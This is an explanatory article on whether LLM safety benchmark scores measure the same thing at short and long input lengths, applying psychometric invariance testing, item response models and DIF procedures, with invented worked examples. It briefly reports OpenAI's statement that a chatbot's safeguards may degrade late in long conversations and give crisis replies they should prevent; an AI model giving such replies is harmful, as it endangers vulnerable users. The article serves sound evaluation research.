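# Do Safety Evaluations Measure the Same Thing at Short and Long Input Lengths?

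## What a safety score is meant to measure, and why input length matters

A safety evaluation tests how a large language model responds to requests that could lead to harm, such as requests for help with fraud. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) that developers cite the scores when they release a model and auditors use them when they advise on its deployment. Most of these tests consist of single requests of at most a few hundred words. In use, the same models read long reports, conversations with hundreds of messages, and the files and program output that a coding agent collects.

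If a safety score means the same thing for short and long inputs, the test has what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test of people has this property when those with the same level of the attribute it measures have the same chance of giving each response, whatever group they belong to. For a safety test, this means that two models with the same tendency to refuse harmful requests should have the same chance of passing a given question, even if one is given a page of input and the other a book.

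### Tokens, context windows and the length of real inputs

Language models process text in tokens, units that can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English: a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. The ratio differs in other languages, and two models may split the same sentence into different tokens. Input length is the number of tokens a model reads before it answers.

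The context window limits how long an input can be. It holds all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this includes the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message, attached documents, the results of any tools the model has used, and the response itself. Each turn of a conversation includes the previous turns, so the input grows even if the user types one line at a time. Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 for that model, with at most 922,000 of them as input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which is known as context rot. A model can therefore go wrong on a long input for reasons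 unrelated to its willingness to refuse.

Few requests come near the limit, but typical inputs have grown. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens at the start of its series to over 6,000 by late 2025. Programming accounted for most of the growth, with requests that routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts for other uses stayed fairly flat in length. Coding agents produce even longer inputs because they call the model again after every tool result. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded about 4,300 sessions of their own work with two such agents. At the median, a call involved about 119,000 tokens of accumulated history, 875 new tokens and 214 output tokens. The 43 developers were using the agents for research on computer systems, so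 these figures describe one demanding kind of use rather than typical use.

A 75-word test prompt is more than a thousand times shorter than that. Yet *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says existing safety benchmarks are typically limited to a single query of, at most, hundreds of words. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) says developers also train and evaluate guardrails, the separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, almost exclusively on brief texts.

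### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

The best-known acknowledgement that length matters for safety is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August after what the company called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may well give a crisis line number, as intended, when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the same long exchange it might give a reply that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. In May 2026 the company announced further updates for risk that emerges over the course of a conversation.

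The statement is credible because OpenAI can observe its own product in use and had little to gain from the admission. But OpenAI did not say how many messages or tokens count as "short" or "long", or how often the model fails at either length. By the two-hundredth message, the user has also said many other things, some of which may have steered the model, so more than length has changed since the first message. The example shows that a correct response early on does not guarantee one later. How much we can still learn about the later response from a score on single-message tests depends on what the score measures.

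### From a prompt to a score

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts with a procedure for scoring the responses. The tester sends each prompt to the model and passes the response to a judge, which labels it safe or unsafe. The safety score is the share of responses the judge labels safe. An item is one prompt together with its scoring rule.

The judge is usually another language model. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. The paper examined 13 judges and found them broadly unlikely to change their evaluations when the context, or the definition of safety they had to apply, differed from their prior notion of safety. This is a weakness when the correct label depends on what the model has read. For example, Lu and colleagues describe a response that repeats cyberattack methods from a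 document to explain how to defend against them. The response is safe, but a judge that has not properly processed the document will label it unsafe.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much safety scores depend on the scoring method. They split five safety benchmarks into prompts and scorers, where a scorer includes the judge, its instructions, its scale and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. Each of 13 open-source models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers were applied to that answer. The scorers differed greatly in strictness. The one from JailbreakBench counts a response as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, whereas the one from ForbiddenQuestions looks for any kind of answer. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of responses unsafe, giving a safety score of 3%, while JailbreakBench's scorer labelled about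 12% of the same responses unsafe, giving a score of about 88%.

Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 in the unsafe rate, against 0.099). Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat that comparison as suggestive, given the small number of models. Still, a drop in the score between 500 and 50,000 tokens may come from the judge unless evaluators keep the scoring rule fixed and check that the judge applies it equally well at both lengths.

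### Constructs and latent traits

Nobody can observe harmfulness or safety directly. Psychologists have the same problem with personality and intelligence, and they call the attribute a test is meant to measure a construct. Whether a test measures its construct is a question of construct validity, a term that goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). For a safety test, the construct might be a tendency to refuse harmful requests or something broader, and many benchmarks leave this vague. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers mention "harmlessness" as a typical case. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed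 to.

Bean and colleagues also point out that the items in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Those items can differ in length, among other things. A request for a phishing email can stand alone in 20 tokens or come at the end of a 50,000-token transcript, and a definition such as "tendency to refuse harmful requests" covers both unless its author narrows it. A benchmark containing only standalone requests samples one part of the set. That part may represent the rest well enough, but this needs checking.

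To check this, psychometricians use a latent trait, an unobserved quantity written θ (theta) that a statistical model infers from responses to many items. Some items are harder to pass than others. Almost any model with safety training will refuse a blunt request for a weapon, but fewer will refuse the same request when it is framed as a scene in a novel. A model that responds safely to both requests gets a higher θ than one that responds safely only to the blunt one. The trait explains the responses, and the safety score is a rough indicator of the trait.

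Psychologists and survey researchers use invariance testing to compare groups of people, speakers of different languages, and, as *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes, the same people at several points in time. Its use with input length is new, and there appears to be no published study that runs a full invariance analysis with length as the grouping variable. *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire* is a typical application to people and concerns a measure of mental health difficulties at ages 3 to 17. If one ethnic group has a higher average score than another, its members may have more difficulties, or respondents in the two groups may understand the questions differently, and only the first would be a finding about mental health.

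*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) tests a similarly named property and reports that outputs shift when the prompt includes discourse that is logically irrelevant to the task. Contextual invariance is stricter than psychometric measurement invariance, which allows responses to change with context as long as the change results from a change in the trait being measured.

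### Four claims about length

"Safety gets worse with longer inputs" can mean at least four things: that the average score falls, that the ranking of models changes, that particular items change meaning, or that the test as a whole measures something else. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. An invented example illustrates the differences. Three models, A, B and C, respond to four items, ordered from the bluntest request to the best disguised. Each item has a 500-token version and a 50,000-token version, and the tester runs every version 100 times. The cells give the number of safe responses, and the score is their average.

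| Model | Input length (tokens) | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 98 | 95 | 88 | 73 | 88.5 |
| B | 500 | 95 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 76.5 |
| C | 500 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 59.5 |
| A | 50,000 | 95 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 76.5 |
| B | 50,000 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 59.5 |
| C | 50,000 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 12 | 40.5 |

The average over the three models falls by 16 points, from 74.8 to 58.8, but none of the other changes on the list has occurred. A still leads B, B still leads C, and the items have kept their order of difficulty. A's row at 50,000 tokens is identical to B's row at 500, and B's row at 50,000 is identical to C's at 500, so a given level of the trait corresponds to the same chance on each item at both lengths. All three models have moved down the same scale by the same step. Their scores drop by different amounts (12, 17 and 19 points) because a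 model that is already close to 100 on an item loses less there, so unequal drops don't by themselves indicate a problem. Someone choosing between A and B could keep using the 500-token scores.

Because the table is invented, we can stipulate that the models changed and the items did not. Real data with the same figures would be equally consistent with all four items becoming harder by the same amount while the models stayed the same. To tell these two explanations apart, an analyst needs some items that can be trusted to behave the same way at both lengths.

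If the 50,000-token rows of A and B were swapped, the overall average would still fall by 16 points and the items would behave as before, but A would drop 29 points and B would lose nothing, so B would score higher at that length. A buyer who relied on the 500-token scores would have picked the wrong model for long documents, even though the test works properly. Models could also change order if their scores moved in opposite directions, and *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that some models refused more and others less at the same context lengths.

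A longer input can change what a single item measures. Suppose that item 2 in the original table asks how to get into a colleague's email account, and that the 50,000-token version puts this request after an IT department's manual in which account recovery is routine work. The request now looks authorised, and the three models give 50, 27 and 12 safe responses to it instead of the 88, 73 and 50 in the table. A at 50,000 tokens still matches B at 500 on the other three items, but it is 38 points lower on item 2. The models' ranking does not change. The extra fall in the average comes from item 2, which now tests whether a model can recognise a harmful request in an official context. An analyst who looked only at total scores would attribute the fall to the models.

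The last possibility is the hardest to detect from scores. Suppose that at 50,000 tokens models often miss the request and reply with a harmless summary of the document, which the judge labels safe. If this happens on all four items, the score mostly reflects how often a model misses the request, and C, the model least inclined to refuse, could score 90 by missing nine requests in ten. The average might rise or stay the same, and the ranking would stay the same if the model that missed the most requests was also the most cautious at 500 tokens.

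## What it means for a test to measure the same thing at two lengths

A test is invariant across input length if

P(X | θ, L) = P(X | θ)

where X is a model's response to an item, θ is the model's level on the latent trait and L is the input length. The left side is the probability of the response given the trait level and the length, and the right side leaves out the length. If the two are equal, someone who already knows a model's trait level learns nothing more about its likely response from being told whether it read 500 tokens or 50,000.

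The definition goes back to a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it to argue that language models' scores on human personality and intelligence tests do not have their usual meaning. Meredith's version has a group of respondents in place of L. An earlier version by Mellenbergh, cited by Van De Schoot and colleagues, also requires that the link between items and trait not depend on the measurement occasion. An occasion is usually a date, but the idea also fits a model that answers the same item at two lengths.

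The equation allows θ to vary, so scores can fall even when the test is invariant, as those of models A, B and C did in the invented example. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish two sources of score differences. Impact is a difference in the trait itself. Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a difference in responses to an item between respondents with the same trait level. A 16-point drop between two lengths could be all impact, all DIF or a mixture.

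Getting the same score at two lengths does not show that a test is invariant, meaning that it measures the same thing at both. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, point out that invariance makes scores comparable but not necessarily equal, and that equal scores can hide a real difference. For example, models might refuse less often at 50,000 tokens, but their score could stay the same because the judge is more lenient with long documents.

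Whether evaluators need invariance depends on what they want to claim. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats comparisons between variants of a prompt as a matter of reliability, where the researcher only wants to know if the output is stable. Invariance may be required when researchers compare systematically varied sets of prompts and interpret a difference in scores as a difference in the construct. A developer can report scores of 75 at 500 tokens and 59 at 50,000 tokens without invariance, but needs it to conclude that the models are less safe at the longer length.

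### The two-parameter logistic model

To test the definition, an analyst needs a formula for the chance of a safe response at each trait level. The two-parameter logistic model is a common choice for responses that are either safe or unsafe:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The difficulty b is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination a is a positive number that sets how steeply that chance rises around b, so an item with a high a sharply separates models just below b from models just above it. The trait has no natural unit, so analysts usually set a reference group's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If the reference group is a set of models tested at 500 tokens, θ = 1 describes a model one standard deviation safer than their average.

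For example, a request for a phishing email might have a = 1.5 and b = 0 at 500 tokens. A model with θ = 1 would then respond safely with probability σ(1.5 × (1 − 0)) = σ(1.5) = 0.82, and a model with θ = −1 with probability σ(−1.5) = 0.18. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the 50,000-token version of the item has a higher difficulty or a lower discrimination.

| Trait level θ | 500 tokens (a = 1.5, b = 0) | 50,000 tokens, b rises (a = 1.5, b = 1) | 50,000 tokens, a falls (a = 0.5, b = 0) |
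|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

If b rises by 1, the item is harder for every model. Wallin and Huang call this uniform DIF because the log odds of a safe response (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a safe response to the chance of an unsafe one) change by the same amount at every trait level. Here they fall by 1.5, which divides the odds by about 4.5. The drop in probability still varies with trait level, as it did for models A, B and C. It is 32 percentage points at θ = 1 and about 14 at θ = −1.

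If a falls to 0.5 instead, the effect depends on the model. At θ = 1 the chance of a safe response drops from 0.82 to 0.62, and at θ = −1 it rises from 0.18 to 0.38. The curves for the two lengths cross at θ = 0. This is non-uniform DIF, and averaging across models can hide it. The two models together average 0.50 at both lengths. The model with the higher θ is still more likely to respond safely at 50,000 tokens, but the gap between the models shrinks from 64 points to 24. Anything that weakens the link between a model's inclination to refuse and the label on its response could have this effect, such as a judge that mislabels many responses to long documents.

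Non-uniform DIF does not always produce a visible crossing. If the long version had a = 0.5 and b = 4, the curves would meet at θ = −2. If the sample had no models below that level, an analyst would see only that the long version was harder for every model, by varying amounts.

Wallin and Huang describe DIF as a reason to inspect an item's content and purpose, not as proof that the item is bad. When a request for access to a colleague's email follows an IT manual, the added difficulty may be what the tester wants to study. They also warn that apparent DIF can arise because the analyst has matched respondents on too few attributes. Two models with the same tendency to refuse may differ in how well they find a request inside a long document. If responses depend on both attributes and the analysis matches on only one, the item will appear to change with length even if it would be invariant in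 a statistical model that includes both.

### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists worked out the standard levels of invariance for factor analysis, which in its basic form deals with continuous scores, such as a judge's rating of a response from 0 to 10. The score on each item is a straight-line function of the trait plus a remainder:

x = ν + λθ + ε

The intercept ν is the expected score of a model with θ = 0. The loading λ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of the trait. The residual ε is the combined effect of everything else on the score, and its variance shows how large those other influences are. Each level adds a requirement to those below it.

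Configural invariance requires only that the same items reflect the same trait, or the same set of traits, at both lengths. It would fail if refusals of cyberattack requests and of self-harm requests reflected one trait at 500 tokens but two separate traits at 50,000. Configural invariance alone does not justify comparing any numbers between the lengths.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models, found a failure at this level. The study gave three models a 60-item questionnaire that sorts human answers cleanly into five personality traits. The models answered while playing a range of personas, with 100 completed questionnaires per setting. In one setting, each item came in a fresh context window. In another, the window also held all the earlier items and the model's answers to them. None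 of the models reproduced the five-trait structure in either setting. Inputs were longer in the second setting, but the study compared models with people rather than one setting with the other, so it cannot show what the added context did. Without personas, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, and a safety test that nearly every model passes would have the same problem.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. A unit of the trait then has the same size at both lengths, so an analyst can compare associations. For example, they could ask whether an extra month of safety training goes with the same gain in the trait at 500 tokens as at 50,000. They still cannot compare average trait levels. If a judge gives every response to a long document one point less than it would give the same response to a short prompt, the loadings remain equal, but the models look less safe on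 long documents than they are.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which rules out that kind of offset. It lets an analyst compare the average trait at the two lengths. A claim that models are less safe on long inputs therefore needs scalar invariance, at least for some of the items.

Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances. It matches the definition at the start, because the distribution of a score at a given θ stays the same only if its spread does too. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies do not test for it because it does not affect comparisons of average trait levels, though researchers dispute how much invariance a comparison needs.

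The levels carry over to the two-parameter model, where discriminations play the part of loadings and difficulties are closely related to intercepts.

| Level | Equal in the factor model | Equal in the two-parameter model | Comparisons it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | Which items reflect which trait | None |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Also the discriminations a | Associations with other variables |
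| Scalar | Also the intercepts ν | Also the difficulties b | Associations and average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | No further requirement | Same as scalar |

The last row differs because a safe-or-unsafe response has no separate residual variance. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a safe response. Uniform differential item functioning (DIF) on an item breaks scalar invariance but not metric invariance, while non-uniform DIF breaks both. When a judge uses ordered categories, such as "harmless", "borderline" and "harmful", each boundary between categories has its own threshold. Lin considers equal thresholds the usual standard for language models, whose responses to such tests are typically ordinal.

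To test the levels, an analyst fits a series of nested statistical models, each adding constraints to the previous one. The configural model estimates all loadings and intercepts separately for each length. The metric model forces the loadings to be equal across lengths, and the scalar model also forces the intercepts to be equal. Adding constraints can never improve the fit to the data, so the analyst looks at how much worse the fit becomes. A chi-square test can check whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce, but with a large sample it rejects the constraints even when the differences between lengths are trivial.

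Many researchers therefore look at the comparative fit index, or CFI, which measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. Its best value is 1. Leitgöb and colleagues give the common rule that a level holds if adding its constraints lowers the CFI by no more than about 0.01. *The longitudinal relationship between subjective exercise experience and physical exercise* reports typical results from a questionnaire that university students answered twice. The CFI was 0.987 for the configural model, 0.984 for the metric, 0.981 for the scalar and 0.976 for the strict. No step lowered the CFI by more than 0.005, so the study accepted all four levels. However, the rule is a convention about fit, and an item can shift enough to matter for a safety decision while the CFI for the whole test barely changes. Finding such an item requires procedures that examine items one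 at a time.

### Harder items or less safe models

Even with more data, none of these tests can show whether every item became harder by the same amount or every model became less safe by that amount. The two-parameter formula contains θ and b only as the difference θ − b, which falls by one whether every item becomes one unit harder or every model becomes one unit less safe. The chance of each response is therefore the same in both cases.

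The invented scores of models A, B and C show this. They follow the two-parameter formula with a = 1 for every item. At 500 tokens, the models have trait levels of 2, 1 and 0, and the four items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0 and 1. Lowering every trait level by 1 gives exactly the scores at 50,000 tokens, and so does raising every difficulty by 1. Running each item more times would let a tester estimate the probabilities more precisely, but not determine which change had happened.

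*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the discriminations are the same in both groups, an analyst can shift one group's average trait by any constant, adjust the item parameters to match, and get the same distribution of data. With at least three items and very large samples, this constant is the only thing the data can't determine, so the analyst needs outside information about just that one number.

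That number comes from an anchor item, which the analyst assumes behaves the same way at both lengths. The table lists three explanations, in units of the trait, for the version of the example where item 2 comes after an IT manual. All three fit the data equally well.

| Assumption | Change in the models | Change in difficulty, items 1, 3 and 4 | Change in difficulty, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1, 3 and 4 did not change | −1 | 0 | +2 |
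| The models did not change | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Item 2 did not change | −3 | −2 | 0 |

An analyst who picked item 2 as the anchor would report that the models had become much less safe and that the other three items had become easier. Both conclusions would be wrong if the first row is the true one. Wallin and Huang give a similar example with five items, three of which are the same in both groups. If an analyst anchors on an item that differs by 0.8, those three appear to differ by 0.8 in the opposite direction. When a single item sets the scale, the analyst cannot tell from the responses whether that item is invariant.

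In every row of the table, however, item 2 has become two units harder relative to the others. Relative shifts between items do not depend on the anchor, so data from the two lengths can show that the difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 has changed, but not which item changed. If the difference between two items stays the same, both may be unchanged, or both may have become harder by the same amount.

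Instead of using an anchor, Chen and colleagues assume that, among the explanations that fit equally well, the one with the smallest total DIF is correct. When all discriminations are equal, this assumption holds if more than half of the items are free of DIF. Expecting most items to be free of DIF is reasonable for a school exam in which a few questions have wording that disadvantages one group. It is riskier for input length, because a 50,000-token document could make every item harder in much the same way. The method would then find no DIF and attribute the whole change to the models.

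If discriminations can also change with length, the unit of the trait is uncertain too. Suppose that every item has b = 0 and that a falls from 1.5 to 0.5 on all of them. The responses would be the same if the items had not changed and every model's trait level had shrunk to a third of its value. We therefore cannot tell from the responses whether the test has become less discriminating or the models have become more alike. An anchor must have the same difficulty and discrimination at both lengths.

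Full invariance is rare in survey data, so requiring every item to pass would rule out most comparisons. Leitgöb and colleagues report a long-standing suggestion that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare averages. Simulation studies have produced mixed results on how safe this is, though a detailed one from 2019 found that it works under a range of conditions. For a safety test, this would mean most items could change with length, as long as a few stayed the same and the analyst knew which ones.

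### The same models at both lengths

Most invariance studies compare separate groups of people, such as Germans and Americans. A test at two lengths normally uses the same models twice, much as researchers in a panel study give the same people the same questionnaire several times.

That changes the statistical model in two places. As Leitgöb and colleagues explain, a panel model replaces the group with the occasion and estimates how strongly respondents' trait levels on one occasion correlate with their levels on the next. For input length, each AI model has two trait levels, θ₅₀₀ and θ₅₀,₀₀₀, and the analyst estimates their correlation along with the two averages. Invariance does not require a high correlation, because AI models can change rank between lengths even when the test measures the same trait at both.

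The other change concerns the residuals, which standard models for separate groups assume to be unrelated between groups. That assumption fails when the 500-token and 50,000-token versions of an item contain the same request. A developer may have trained a model heavily on phishing, for example, so that it refuses both versions more often than its general trait level would predict. Panel studies handle this by letting the residuals of the same item correlate across occasions, which *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* describes as common practice. In the two-parameter model, an analyst can add a term u for each pair of model and item and keep it the same at both lengths:

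P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b) + u)

Leaving out u would make θ₅₀₀ and θ₅₀,₀₀₀ look more closely related than they are, because the resemblance that comes from the shared request would be attributed to the general trait. A short test would then seem to predict long-input behaviour better than it does.

Testing the same models at both lengths also gives a more precise estimate of the average change than testing different models at each. Suppose 20 models have trait levels with a standard deviation of 1 at each length and a correlation of 0.8 between lengths. If we ignore the error in measuring each model's trait, the standard error of the average change is √(2 × (1 − 0.8)/20), or 0.14. With 20 models at one length and 20 different ones at the other, it would be √(2/20), or 0.32. Using different models would therefore require five times as many at each length to get the same precision.

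The comparison with people is limited because a person may change between two occasions, whereas a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same whether it reads 500 tokens or 50,000. Evaluators therefore have to decide, before they look at the data, whether θ is a property of the weights or the tendency a model shows when it reads inputs of a given length. If θ is a property of the weights, it cannot change with length. This solves the identification problem, since the models' shift is then zero and every remaining difference belongs to the items. But it also makes it impossible to find that a model is less safe on long inputs, because any such result would count as harder items. If θ is the tendency at a given length, a test with good anchors can detect a loss of safety.

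With the second option and an anchor in place, panel methods can divide a change in an item's average score into parts. The formula that Leitgöb and colleagues present is

change in score = change in ν + (change in λ × average θ at the second occasion) + (λ at the first occasion × change in average θ)

Suppose a judge rates safety from 0 to 10. At 500 tokens, an item has ν = 6 and λ = 1.5, and the average θ is 1, so the average rating is 7.5. At 50,000 tokens, ν is 5.5, λ is 1 and the average θ is 0.5, so the average rating is 6.0. Of the 1.5-point drop, 0.5 comes from the change in ν, 0.25 from the change in λ and 0.75 from the change in θ. Half of the drop therefore comes from the item and half from the models. In studies of people, researchers link changes in ν and λ to mental processes, such as a shift in a worker's idea of good pay after a large raise, but only the arithmetic carries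 over to language models.

Sometimes the items change so much that researchers give up on the comparison. Van De Schoot and colleagues describe a study of soldiers who completed a measure of posttraumatic stress before and after their time in Afghanistan or Iraq. The thresholds were too unstable for a meaningful comparison, so the researchers recommended treating the before and after scores as separate constructs. The equivalent for a safety test would be to report a 500-token score and a 50,000-token score without subtracting one from the other.

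Someone applying these methods must also decide what counts as one respondent. Sühr and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on whether a language model is an individual or a population from which each run draws a member. For comparing lengths, it is natural to treat one version of a model with fixed settings as a respondent and repeated runs as repeated trials. The tester then has to use the same version at both lengths, but Lin warns that providers sometimes update models without notice. More runs of one model make the estimates of its probabilities more precise, but they do not add respondents. Sühr and colleagues also point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a small number of pre-trained models, so even a large set of models may contain fewer independent respondents than its size suggests.

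Length can also be treated as a continuous variable, instead of the two categories used in the examples so far. Wallin and Huang describe moderated nonlinear factor analysis, which lets the average trait and each item's parameters vary smoothly with such a variable. With tests at 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 tokens, an analyst could estimate how much an item's difficulty rises for each tenfold increase in length. This assumes a steady rise, so an item whose difficulty changes abruptly once a document no longer resembles a normal request would need a different curve.

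## Finding the items that behave differently at long inputs

To test an item for differential item functioning (DIF), an analyst compares results on that item at two input lengths, say 500 and 50,000 tokens, for models with the same trait level. The score or trait estimate used to match the results is called the matching variable, and the choice of this variable can affect the test's outcome as much as the item does. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure and logistic regression usually match on total scores. Lord's chi-square and multi-group item response models compare estimated difficulties and discriminations, which the analyst must first put on one scale using anchor items.

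### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Mantel and Haenszel published their procedure in 1959 for studies of disease. To apply it to a test, the analyst sorts results into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. Suppose 12 models each answer an item five times at 500 tokens and five times at 50,000. The analyst ranks the models by their total score on the other items at 500 tokens and puts four in each of three bands, so every band holds 20 results per length. The counts in the table are invented.

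| Band | Safe at 500 tokens (of 20) | Safe at 50,000 tokens (of 20) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Middle | 14 | 9 | 2.9 |
| High | 19 | 16 | 4.8 |

In the low band, the odds of a safe response are 8 to 12 at 500 tokens and 4 to 16 at 50,000, so they are 2.7 times as high at 500. To combine the bands, let A and B be the safe and unsafe counts at 500 tokens, C and D the safe and unsafe counts at 50,000, and N the number of results in the band, here 40. The common odds ratio is

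α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

The numerator is 3.2 + 3.85 + 1.9 = 8.95 and the denominator is 1.2 + 1.35 + 0.4 = 2.95, so the odds ratio is 3.0. Among models in the same band, the odds of a safe response are about three times as high at 500 tokens as at 50,000.

If length made no difference within bands, we would expect 35 safe responses at 500 tokens, but there were 41. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square for that gap is 5.2, above the cut-off of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) follows guidelines from the testing organisation ETS that treat an odds ratio below 1.5 as negligible and one of 2 or more as large, whichever group has the advantage. By that rule, the item has large DIF.

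The procedure works best for uniform DIF, because opposite effects in the low and high bands could cancel out in the common ratio.

### Matching on the short total or on each length's own total

In this example, each model stays in its band from 500 tokens. The ratio of 3.0 therefore compares models that were equally safe at 500 tokens, and it includes any general loss of safety. If the models had become less safe in general, most other items would also have ratios above 1.

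The analyst can remove a general change by matching the 50,000-token results on the models' totals at 50,000 tokens. Suppose every model's total has dropped by exactly one band. Models in the middle band at 500 tokens now have totals typical of the low band, and models in the high band now have totals typical of the middle band, so the same 120 responses are matched differently.

| Band by total at the same length | Safe at 500 tokens | Safe at 50,000 tokens |
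|---|---|---|
| Below low | no results | 4 of 20 |
| Low | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Middle | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| High | 19 of 20 | no results |

Only the low and middle bands contain results from both lengths, so a third of the data drops out. The common odds ratio is now 3.6/5.1, or 0.7, with a chi-square of 0.2. The large DIF has disappeared, and this item may have become slightly easier relative to the others.

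Which version is right depends on how the evaluator defines θ. If θ is a property of a model's weights, the evaluator should use one total for both lengths, and the item has DIF. If θ is the model's tendency at a given length, each length needs its own total, and the item does not have DIF.

Using each length's own total has a drawback, because each item is then judged against all the other items. The comparison would miss a shift common to every item, and if long documents made half of the items much harder, the unaffected half would look easier. The usual remedy is purification, which means removing the flagged items from the total and testing again until the list of flagged items stops changing. Zeinfeld and colleagues also leave the item under test out of its own matching score, so that a response doesn't affect which group it is compared with.

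The matching score can matter in real safety data too. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found that most DIF flags between developers disappeared when they used narrower matching scores.

### Why the analyst should resample models

The chi-square of 5.2 is calculated as if the 120 results were independent, but they come from only 12 models. Repeated runs of one model tend to agree, so they contain less information than independent results would. However, a model's peculiarities on a request often carry over from one length to the other, which makes the difference between the lengths more stable.

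The two errors have opposite effects on the interval's width and need not cancel. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of 1.3 to 7.3 for the odds ratio of 3.0. Suppose that, within a band, two runs of the same model at the same length have a correlation of 0.5. If a model's peculiarities on the item don't carry over to the other length at all, the variance is about three times what the formula gives, and the interval widens to between 0.7 and 13.9. This interval includes 1, so the analyst could no longer claim that the item has DIF. If the peculiarities carry over completely, the variance is half what the formula gives, and the interval shrinks to between 1.6 and 5.7.

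Resampling models avoids having to guess. The analyst draws 12 models at random, with replacement, from the original 12 and keeps all ten results for each drawn model together. They then form the bands again and recompute the odds ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios is the interval. Because each drawn model keeps its results at both lengths, the interval reflects the pairing and the agreement between runs, which would both be lost if the analyst resampled individual responses.

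A paired test alone could show that an item's results change with input length, but not that they change more than the models' general tendency would predict. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) pairs Chinese and English responses from the same model, item and repetition. It includes McNemar-type tests of whether an item gets a usable answer, which count only the pairs where this differs between the two languages. The paper does not treat its results as conventional differential item functioning (DIF) because it does not adjust for a latent trait.

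### Logistic regression

Logistic regression replaces the bands with a formula:

log odds of a safe response = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the model's total on the other items, and G is 0 at 500 tokens and 1 at 50,000. An item has uniform DIF if β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not. If β₃ differs from zero, the effect of length varies with the model's total, and the DIF is non-uniform. Without the β₃ term, an odds ratio of 3.0 in favour of 500 tokens corresponds to a β₂ of about −1.1.

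The analyst fits the formula with R alone, then adds G, then their product, and tests whether each addition improves the fit. With enough data, even tiny effects become statistically significant, so Zeinfeld and colleagues also required a minimum improvement of 0.035 in McFadden's R², a measure of fit. They compared students with chatbots on a 22-item chemistry test and a 40-item university entrance exam. Six chatbots took each test 20 times, which gave 120 artificial students.

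Zeinfeld and colleagues used a check for false alarms that would be easy to copy. They replaced the chatbots with random samples of students, so that no real group difference remained, and ran both procedures 50 times on each test. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many items once or twice and a few in up to 10% of runs. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but in more than 10% of runs it flagged three chemistry items that barely separated strong students from weak ones. They concluded that logistic regression was the more reliable method. But most of the Mantel-Haenszel false-alarm rates were no higher than a 5% significance level allows, so the evidence against Mantel-Haenszel is modest.

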